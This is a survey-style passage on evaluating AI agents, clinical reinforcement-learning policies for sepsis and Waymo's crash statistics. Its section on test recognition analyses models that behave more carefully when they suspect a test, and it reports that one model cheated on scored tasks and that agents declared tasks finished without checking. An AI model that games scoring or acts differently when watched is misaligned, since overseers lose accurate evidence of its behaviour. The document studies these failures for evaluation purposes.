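A more direct test is to remove something the agent needs and see whether it asks. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In one task about a company takeover, they deleted a figure for the buyer's market value relative to its earnings, which was needed to calculate the answer. The correct answer stayed the same, but the agent first had to ask a simulated user for the missing figure. Across five of the models, removing information from the user's request hurt performance on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks in everyday software, far more than any of the study's 11 other kinds of change. This suggests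 that many agents guessed or carried on when they should have asked, although some may have asked and then failed for another reason.

### Wrong answer keys and doubtful grades

Agent benchmarks still need a way to decide what counts as success, and their answer keys can be wrong. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors, such as incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, according to Rabanser and colleagues, who therefore used only the other 26 for their main results.

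Suppose an agent handles all 50 tasks properly and is 95% confident each time. If the answer key marks its work wrong on the 24 faulty tasks, its measured success rate is 52%, and it appears overconfident by 43 percentage points. Its consistency would still be perfect because it would fail the same 24 tasks on every run. The real results fit this pattern. Accuracy and calibration improved when the researchers dropped the faulty tasks, while consistency and robustness did not reliably change.

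Removing bad tasks also makes the sample smaller. With 26 tasks, each one accounts for almost 4 percentage points. Running a task five times gives more information about that task but none about other requests customers might make.

The safety results depend on GPT-4o, which read the records and looked for broken rules, such as failing to check a customer's identity. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The study found that most violations were of low or moderate severity, but this depends partly on how it converted GPT-4o's scores into severity levels. GPT-4o's instructions described a score from 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high" severity and gave exposed personal data as an example. The final measure counted those scores as medium, with half the weight of the worst violations. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall reliability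 score so that averaging would not hide a rare disaster.

### Failures that raise no alarm

Studies from the second half of 2026 suggest that agents have much more trouble with failures that show no sign of an error, such as a website that reports success without saving the change, than with obvious ones such as a timeout.

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, built their own versions of seven websites, including Gmail and Amazon, and wrote 519 tasks for them. Each agent attempted every task once on the normal site and once on an altered site. The alterations included slow pages, misleading duplicates of a product and false success messages. The instruction and the required result stayed the same, and every alteration left a way to finish the task that a competent user could find. The researchers scored what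 the site had actually stored, whatever the agent said it had done. The table shows the six agents that read the pages as text:

| Agent | Success, normal site | Success, altered site | Drop (points) | Failed when the agent declared the altered task finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 20.6 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 | 65% |
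| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 | 85% |

On average, the agents failed on the altered site in nearly half of the tasks they had solved on the normal one. Each agent had only one attempt per version, so some of those failures would have happened without the alterations. The published rates imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 156 tasks only on the normal site and about 13 only on the altered one. Chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers, so the alterations caused most of the failures. Two of the agents also repeated 140 of the tasks three times, and their scores dropped by about 27 points on average.

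People's success rate fell less. On 140 of the tasks, it dropped from 76.4% to 66.4% on a first attempt, and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they repeated the task immediately. Most of the altered tasks were therefore still possible. The size of the human drop is less certain, because only four people made the main recordings, different people did the normal and altered versions of each task, and their first-attempt success on normal sites ranged from 60% to 89%.

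In 75% of the failures the researchers classified for these six agents, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. The most damaging kind of alteration was a forged success message, which led to failure in 70% of 504 attempts. In one of these attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return, received a false confirmation and stopped without checking the order's status. The agents had been instructed to verify that the task was complete before stopping. Letting them work longer would probably not help, since they chose to stop.

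The agents' weakness does not depend entirely on the three largest groups of alterations, because each agent still lost 10 to 19 points when the researchers left those groups out. A critic could still fairly object to using the percentages as forecasts, on the grounds that real websites seldom report success falsely and the study therefore exaggerates how often agents would fail in practice.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with tools. Giving a tool a false description lowered the success rate of Hunyuan-3-High by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5.3 and adding a nonexistent one by 4.3. A missing tool is obvious, but a tool with a false description still runs without an error. The groups contained only 19 to 23 cases each and had different mixes of tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

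Their results for the newest models are better but uncertain. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 85.5 to 80.6, Claude Opus 5's from 81.0 to 68.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 88.0 to 47.0. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 5 fell from 32.0% to 28.3%, but its normal score comes from one attempt at each of 25 tasks, of which it solved eight. If it had solved seven, its normal score would have been 28.0% and there would have been no drop. The 25 tasks were those for which all runs finished within the researchers' computing budget, so they may not represent the whole benchmark.

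Other results from 2026 show that the effect on an agent depends heavily on the kind of change. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes a web agent tested with delays of up to three seconds, shuffled hidden labels in the page code, and a repeat of the tasks a week later. Its success fell by at most 2.1 points, compared with 3.6 to 4.4 for two rival methods. The agent's developers ran this test themselves, but small losses are plausible because none of the changes gave the agent false information. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), interface disturbances reduced the success of desktop and web agents by between 13.8% and 42.9% of its original level and made their behaviour less safe. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found that tool-using agents with high normal scores did much worse after changes, especially changes to what the tools returned. Evaluators who claim that an agent "withstands tool problems" therefore need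 to specify whether the agent could see that there was a problem.

### When an agent recognises a test

All of these studies assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in real use. This assumption is safer for a robot arm than for a language model, which may have been trained on text about benchmarks and may recognize an invented customer or an implausible website as a sign of a test. If the model acts more carefully when a situation looks like a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

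The size of the error depends on two differences. Let $r$ be the probability that the agent takes a test for a test, and $f$ the probability that it mistakes real work for a test. Let $a$ be the rate at which it follows the rules when it believes it is in a test, and $b$ the rate when it does not. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then

$$\text{rate in tests} - \text{rate in real use} = (r - f)(a - b).$$

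Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. It follows the rules 99% of the time when it suspects a test and 90% of the time otherwise. It will then follow the rules in 97.2% of tests but only 90.9% of real tasks, so it will break them more than three times as often in real tasks as in tests. Recognition does not bias the test result if the agent behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, because $a - b$ is then zero, or if it suspects a test equally often in both settings.

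Test-specific behaviour can badly distort a result. METR could not make a robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated. It exploited things that existed only because the tasks were scored, so its results were a poor guide to how it would perform in ordinary work. The cheating does not show how the model would have behaved if it had believed the tasks were real, which an evaluator would need to know to estimate $a - b$.

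To look for signs that an agent had noticed their changes, Xu and colleagues read the full records of 30 attempts, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after a change although it had completed the unchanged task. In 27 attempts, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. It did not say in any of the 30 that it suspected someone had altered its instructions, background information or tools. In 13, it accepted a wrong value and used it in later work. These failures look like ordinary carelessness rather than a reaction to being tested. But the sample contains only failures, so it would miss an agent that recognised a change as deliberate and passed for that reason. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down.

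An evaluator can estimate $r$ and $f$ by showing a model a mix of test records and real ones and asking it which are which. Estimating $a - b$ requires an experiment on behaviour. For example, the evaluator can give an agent the same task with and without details that reveal a test, such as a placeholder web address or a customer called "Test User", and compare what the agent does.

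## Judging a policy from records of past decisions

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Records of past decisions avoid this problem because they come from real work. Hospitals have many such records, but they contain physicians' decisions, not the agent's. Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how a new policy would have performed. Researchers use it where trying the new policy directly would be dangerous, as in treating sepsis.

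### Reweighting old decisions

Suppose physicians gave a drug to one in ten patients of a certain kind, and an agent would give it to all of them. The treated patients show how the agent's choice turns out, but there are ten times too few of them, so the evaluator counts each one ten times and ignores the rest. Importance sampling does this for whole sequences of decisions. Let $b(a \mid s)$ be the probability that physicians choose action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the probability that the agent does. For $N$ patients with $H$ decisions each, where $R_n$ is the return for patient $n$, the estimate is

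$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_{n,t} \mid s_{n,t})}{b(a_{n,t} \mid s_{n,t})}.$$

With enough records, this estimate comes close to the agent's true expected return if three conditions hold. The evaluator must know how likely the physicians were to choose each action, $s$ must include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and physicians must sometimes have done what the agent would do.

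This method can need an enormous number of records. Suppose physicians chose the agent's preferred action 10% of the time at each of five steps, and the agent always chooses it. Only $0.1^5$ of the records, or 1 in 100,000, match the agent at every step. Each of those has a weight of $1/0.1^5 = 100{,}000$, and the rest have a weight of zero. In a hospital with 10,000 records, the chance that even one matches is about 10%. If none matches, the estimated survival rate is zero, and if one matches and that patient lived, it is 100,000/10,000 = 10, or 1,000%. The average over many such hospitals would be correct, but no single hospital could use its own estimate.

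Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. This keeps the survival rate between 0% and 100%, at the price of some bias, but a single matching patient can still decide the result. The effective sample size shows how serious this is:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}.$$

If 25 records have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, the effective sample size is 25. If only three records have nonzero weights, and those weights are 8, 1 and 1, the effective sample size is 100/66, or about 1.5, because one patient's record has 80% of the total weight.

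*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* measured the problem in records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. The researchers trained a treatment policy on 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 of those patients had a non-zero weight. Their intensive care stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients, because physicians have more chances to depart from the policy during a long stay. Even a policy that always copied the physicians' most common choice matched the full course of treatment for only 167 patients. If the true survival rate were 80%, chance alone would typically shift an estimate based on 25 patients by 8 percentage points, which is more than most treatments could be expected to improve survival.

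Doubly robust estimators reduce this variation by adding a model that predicts the return. If $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is the model's prediction for action $a$ in situation $s$, then for a single decision

$$\hat{J}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\hat{Q}\big(s_n, \pi(s_n)\big) + w_n\big(R_n - \hat{Q}(s_n, a_n)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the return the model predicts if the agent had made the decisions. The second corrects that prediction using the model's errors on patients whose physicians did what the agent would have done. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the estimated probabilities of the physicians' decisions are right, but may not be if both are wrong. In the sepsis records, it varied less than importance sampling alone but was too high because the model's predictions were too high. The model predicted a return of about 70 for the learned policy, although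 a policy under which every patient survived would have scored only about 50 unless it also shortened their stays.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known claim of this kind came from Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Their program, the AI Clinician, chooses doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They developed it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. The method had five steps:

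1. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks, described by 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 patient states.
3. Five dose levels for each treatment gave 25 possible actions.
4. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, and left out transitions seen fewer than five times.
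5. They calculated the policy with the highest expected return in the resulting model, with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death.

They did this with 500 different clusterings and kept the policy with the best lower confidence limit under weighted importance sampling. To avoid weights of zero, they assumed that the policy would take its recommended action 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions. This gives every record some weight, but hardly changes which records determine the estimate. If physicians chose the recommended action and another action equally often, a record with the recommended action still gets 2,376 times the weight of a record with the other action at that step.

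In the test hospitals, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the physicians. A value of 84.5 implies that no more than about 8% of patients would die, compared with the 16.4% who did. The AI Clinician favoured less fluid and more vasopressor, and its policy would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of the actual 17%.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, and rose as the doses moved away in either direction. A useless policy can produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that the advice was good. Suppose 100 mildly ill patients receive no vasopressor and 5 die, while 100 severely ill patients receive a high dose and 40 die. A policy that never recommends vasopressors matches the physicians' decisions for the first group and differs from them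 for the second. Mortality is 5% where the doses match and 40% where they differ, even if withholding the drug would have killed most of the severely ill patients.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, which three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote, used real records to plot mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. It compared a learned policy similar to the AI Clinician, a policy that chose at random and a policy of never treating anyone. All three produced a U-shaped curve with mortality lowest where the doses matched, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. The random policy looked good because most of the dose levels were tiny compared with the highest, so most of its recommendations amounted to almost no treatment.

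### The dispute over healthy patients

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to an odd result in the original paper. In most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs outscored the physicians. They argued that the evaluation gives almost no weight to patients whom the program would treat differently from their physicians. The physicians' score falls when very sick patients die despite good care, but a program can avoid this penalty by recommending different treatment for those patients.

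Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), that the no-drug policy's score is misleading because it comes only from the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy did not benefit in the same way, because a policy biased towards untreated patients would mostly recommend no treatment, and theirs recommended more vasopressor than physicians gave. This rules out the possibility that their policy scored well by mostly recommending no treatment. But a policy that often recommends drugs can still agree with physicians mainly about patients who were going to recover, so the reply does not show that the estimate of 84.5 is sound.

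The reply also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, physicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This is reassuring about any single dose, because physicians had used the recommended treatments too. The evaluation could still rest on very few records, since if physicians chose the recommended action 5% of the time at each of five steps, only 1 record in 3.2 million would match the policy. In another check of the model, simulated patients given the physicians' treatments died at a rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the real rate of 22.5%. This supports the model where the data are plentiful but does not show how well it predicts the results of the program's own choices.

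Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the program, which recommended no treatment for one patient during much of a 15-hour period of dangerously low blood pressure. The reply to this criticism is stronger. Their version used data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and divided time into one-hour blocks instead of four-hour ones. A different model's recommendations for one patient show little about the AI Clinician itself.

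### Missing information and the choice of reward

Physicians act on things that no database contains, such as how a patient looks. If these signs also predict death, they distort the comparison between treatments, a problem called hidden confounding. No statistical test can establish that the records contain every such factor. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a demonstration by Oberst and Sontag (2019), who used a sepsis simulator so that they could compare a policy's estimated performance with its actual performance. They hid the simulated patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning program. Off-policy evaluation gave an optimistic estimate of the learned policy, but the policy performed badly when they ran it in the simulator.

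Even recorded information can be misleading after a program compresses it. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* sorted the same patients into 100 groups several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on just 26% of treatment choices, so the method failed a basic consistency check.

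The two sides also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues objected that a program rewarded only for eventual survival never learns that vasopressors exist to raise blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that survival is what matters to patients, and cited trials in which treatments improved short-term measurements but worsened survival. Both arguments have merit, because a reward that comes only at the end makes it hard to tell which of many doses helped, while a reward for good readings along the way can teach a program to improve the readings without helping the patient.

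### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), a later study by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), covered a narrower decision. The patients were already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor, and each hour the program decided only whether to start a second drug, vasopressin. Because the program had two options instead of 25, more records could match its choices. The program's reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a sign of poor blood supply to the tissues.

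The researchers developed the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 628 more from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others. In the outside hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas physicians started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. The rule scored better than the physicians' decisions under weighted importance sampling. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If the death rate were otherwise 40%, odds 19% lower would correspond to a rate of about 35%.

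Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain this away. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that the factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, analysts approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, then invert it if it is below 1. Here $RR = 1/\sqrt{0.81} = 1.11$ and $E = 1.46$. A hidden variable that made patients 1.46 times as likely to receive the recommended treatment, and divided their risk of death by 1.46, could explain the whole association. By the same formula, a variable with ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to move the upper end of the interval to "no effect". The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon physicians had dealt with it, and either might plausibly have such an effect.

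The association also depended on the researchers' choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they gave all parts of the reward equal weight, used two-hour steps, or discounted later rewards more heavily. It did pass two tests designed to reveal confounding. In one, the researchers found no reliable link between following the rule and whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour. These results are somewhat reassuring, but such tests can miss a confounder.

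Randomised trials of vasopressin have been less encouraging. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that two large trials, VASST and VANISH, found no overall reduction in deaths. *ABC'S of AI* (2026) cites pooled trial results with a relative risk of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) and advises caution because the OVISS benefit is larger than these results suggest. But the trials mainly tested whether to use the drug, while OVISS tested when to start it. In VASST, patients with less severe shock seemed to do better with vasopressin, which fits the idea of starting early, although later studies often fail to confirm such subgroup results.

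### Errors that a good average hides

A policy can improve the average outcome while harming the patients who most need help. If it saves 2 extra lives per 100 among the 90% of patients who are easy to treat and loses 10 per 100 among the rest, it still saves 0.8 lives per 100 overall. An expert who reads individual recommendations may see the danger without calculating anything. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* describes sepsis policies that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program selected an option that physicians had almost never tried.

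*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of evidence for a newer program. Its policy scored an estimated 2.97 points higher than the physicians' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61), based on weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients. Among patients for whom the reasonable treatments varied widely, it scored an estimated 1.43 points lower than the physicians'. That deficit could be due to chance, but the drop relative to other patients was statistically reliable.

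Five sepsis experts then rated every possible treatment for six complex cases. By their ratings, always following the program would have led to the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions, while physicians without help chose it in 47.1%. The ratings were consistent with the estimates for complex patients, but the overall average did not reveal the problem.

The researchers also gave the program's advice to 228 physicians. Those who saw a single recommended treatment chose the best option in 56.3% of decisions, far more often than the program did. They seldom copied the advice, and when it was poor, many chose a neighbouring dose. Several participants said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. The improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The results more firmly support the conclusion that an adviser's accuracy does not determine how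 good the final decisions are.

The AI Clinician's developers also studied how physicians respond to advice. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the program against four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) used the AI Clinician's suggested doses for 24 patients in an experiment on how advice changes prescriptions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians treated a mannequin in a simulated ward and said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those they referred to a senior colleague, but also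 29% of safe ones.

The researchers wrote these recommendations themselves, so the result measures the physicians' performance, not the AI Clinician's. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, and subtler errors would be harder to catch. At these rates, if 5% of a program's recommendations were unsafe, physicians would stop about 42 unsafe and 276 safe ones in every 1,000, and let 8 or 9 unsafe ones through.

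### Departing from practice only with evidence

Designers can also build caution into the policy itself. In *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, Sonabend and colleagues (2020) proposed a program that follows the experts' usual choice unless a statistical test supports a different one. The user sets how strong the evidence must be and can require more where errors are dangerous.

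Suppose, as a simplified example, that 70% of 400 patients survived with the usual treatment and 80% of 30 similar patients survived with an alternative. An ordinary program would switch to the alternative, but a cautious one would keep the usual treatment because the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7.7 points. If 300 patients had received the alternative with the same survival rate, the standard error would be about 3.3 points and the cautious program would also switch.

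This caution helps keep the program from recommending a treatment just because hardly anyone has tried it. It also keeps the policy close to past practice, so more records match it and the evaluation becomes more reliable. It can't correct for hidden confounding. If physicians reserved the alternative for patients who looked stronger, more records would only make a false conclusion look more certain. Caution is also a drawback when usual practice is poor, because the program will keep copying it until the evidence is strong.

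### Why a trial is still necessary

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so sicker patients are equally likely to end up in either group, including those who are sicker in ways nobody recorded. Neither reweighted records nor expert ratings can ensure this. Experts can spot a dangerous dose, but *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that in sepsis the effect of a treatment on any one patient is largely unknowable. Records and ratings also share a weakness, because if physicians wrongly avoid a treatment, the records will contain few examples of it and the same physicians will rate it poorly.

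A trial can also reveal harm caused by how people use a system. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that had performed well on past records but led to worse outcomes once hospitals introduced it.

However, trials are slow and expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 40% to 37%, a trial would need about 8,200 patients, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. Kalimouttou and colleagues add that even a trial with three or four groups can compare only a few of the possible strategies. Records are therefore useful for choosing which policies to test in a trial, and for discarding those that look bad even when the analysis favours them.

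No randomised trial appears to have tested the AI Clinician or the OVISS rule on patients, and Kalimouttou and colleagues call for one before anyone uses their rule at the bedside. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a related trial, VASSPR, in which hospitals alternate between two strategies. One is to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other is to wait until it reaches 0.4. Both are within normal practice, and physicians can depart from either for an individual patient. The results, which don't seem to be available yet, could show whether starting early saves lives, but not whether following the OVISS rule gives better timing than a fixed threshold. Testing that would require a trial that randomly assigns physicians or hospitals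 to receive the rule's advice.

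## Watching systems in use: self-driving cars

Nobody randomly assigns journeys to human or automated drivers, so self-driving cars have no equivalent of the randomised trial that the sepsis programs still need. Evaluators instead rely on records of what happens on public roads. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest record. Its robotaxis carry passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, in conditions that no tester arranged. Lawmakers have begun to define the standard of human driving that such cars must match.

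### Making crash rates comparable

Comparing crashes per mile for automated vehicles and human drivers requires counting the same kinds of crashes for both. Companies that run automated vehicles must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Until June 2025 this included almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Figures for human drivers come mostly from police reports, which leave out many crashes. Waymo uses a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Police records would then include only 68% of these crashes, so Waymo multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47.

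The human and company figures must also use the same unit. A company counts how often its own cars crash, so the human figure must count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. If a fleet that matched the human average were compared with the first figure, it would look more than 70% worse than average.

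Finally, self-driving cars and human drivers should be compared in the same places. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. People crash more often per mile late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

### What the comparisons find

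The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance (95% interval 39% to 99%). The largest reduction, 96% (87% to 99%), was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

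Waymo's newest figures use the same method and run to June 2026, when its cars had driven 271.3 million miles. The crash counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a standard calculation for counts, which treats the human crash rate as exactly known.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
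|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

The correction for unreported crashes affects only the middle row. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The first row depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it has the report. Even if five more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 86%.

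Waymo's researchers chose the methods and calculated the human crash rates. Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes* summarises a common complaint, made in a Bloomberg report, that much of the evidence for robotaxi safety comes from the company itself. But the crash reports are public and Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can repeat the analysis.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did so by lowering the automated crash count instead of raising the human one to include unreported crashes. They read the written accounts of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower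 (60% to 75%) than the human rate of 4.06. The three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, and had submitted the study to a journal when they released it.

This method relies on judgement, but the researchers would have had to misjudge many incidents to create the whole difference. They set aside 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, 139 more than the researchers counted, so 45% of those 308 decisions would have to be mistaken. Across all companies, the reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the incidents set aside, which suggests that the share of mistakes was much lower. Adding 16% of the 308 to Waymo's total would still leave its rate about 44% below the human one.

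The two analyses find almost the same reduction in injury crashes (81% from IIHS, 82% from Waymo) but different rates. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 per million miles and Waymo's at 0.28, both well under half of the figures in the table. The gap is much wider in San Francisco, where Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo claims a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but the reduction would be about 64% if the human rate were 1.9. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

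Some differences between Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes are still hard to adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human crashes, and slower crashes injure fewer people. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes the car was empty, which helps to explain the low injury rate but not the low rate of airbag deployments, since Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board.

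Results for particular kinds of crash can be much less certain. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but this is based on only two crashes. Crashes with cyclists were 19% more frequent, but there were only three, so the interval runs from 62% fewer to 269% more. In Waymo's later data, its cars had nine injury crashes involving cyclists where human drivers would have had 65, which is clear evidence of a reduction.

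### Which human drivers?

All these comparisons use average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose impaired drivers cover 10% of all miles and crash six times as often as careful ones. If careful drivers crash at rate $c$, the average is

$$0.9c + 0.1 \times 6c = 1.5c.$$

A car that crashes 20% less often than average would have a crash rate of $1.2c$, which is 20% higher than a careful driver's. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than average, so they would have more of these crashes than careful drivers only if careful drivers' rate were less than a fifth of the average. Nobody knows careful drivers' actual rate, because no one records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

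Robotaxis can also be compared with professional drivers. In July 2026 a report from Hunter College in New York claimed that Waymo's cars were in crashes causing death or serious injury 1.5 times as often as the city's for-hire drivers. Its researchers have since retracted the safety analysis because of problems with the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. The claim would have been weak even with correct data, because it compared Waymo's driving in other cities with human driving in New York and relied on only three Waymo crashes. The 95% interval for the underlying number of crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8.

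Other robotaxi companies must report crashes but not mileage, and most publish little or no mileage data, so even a simple comparison of crash rates is impossible. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports. This method can show which types make up an unusually large share of automated cars' crashes, but not how often those cars crash. Waymo's rate of rear-end injury crashes, for example, is 48% lower than expected from human drivers. Rear-end collisions still make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with about 17% of those expected from human drivers, because other types of crash fell even further. An analyst who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that Waymo was bad at avoiding rear-end collisions.

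### Why deaths take so many miles

Deaths matter most, but they are too rare for most fleets to measure. If fatal events happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

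*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of calculation to the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet must drive $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish a car's safety before its release.

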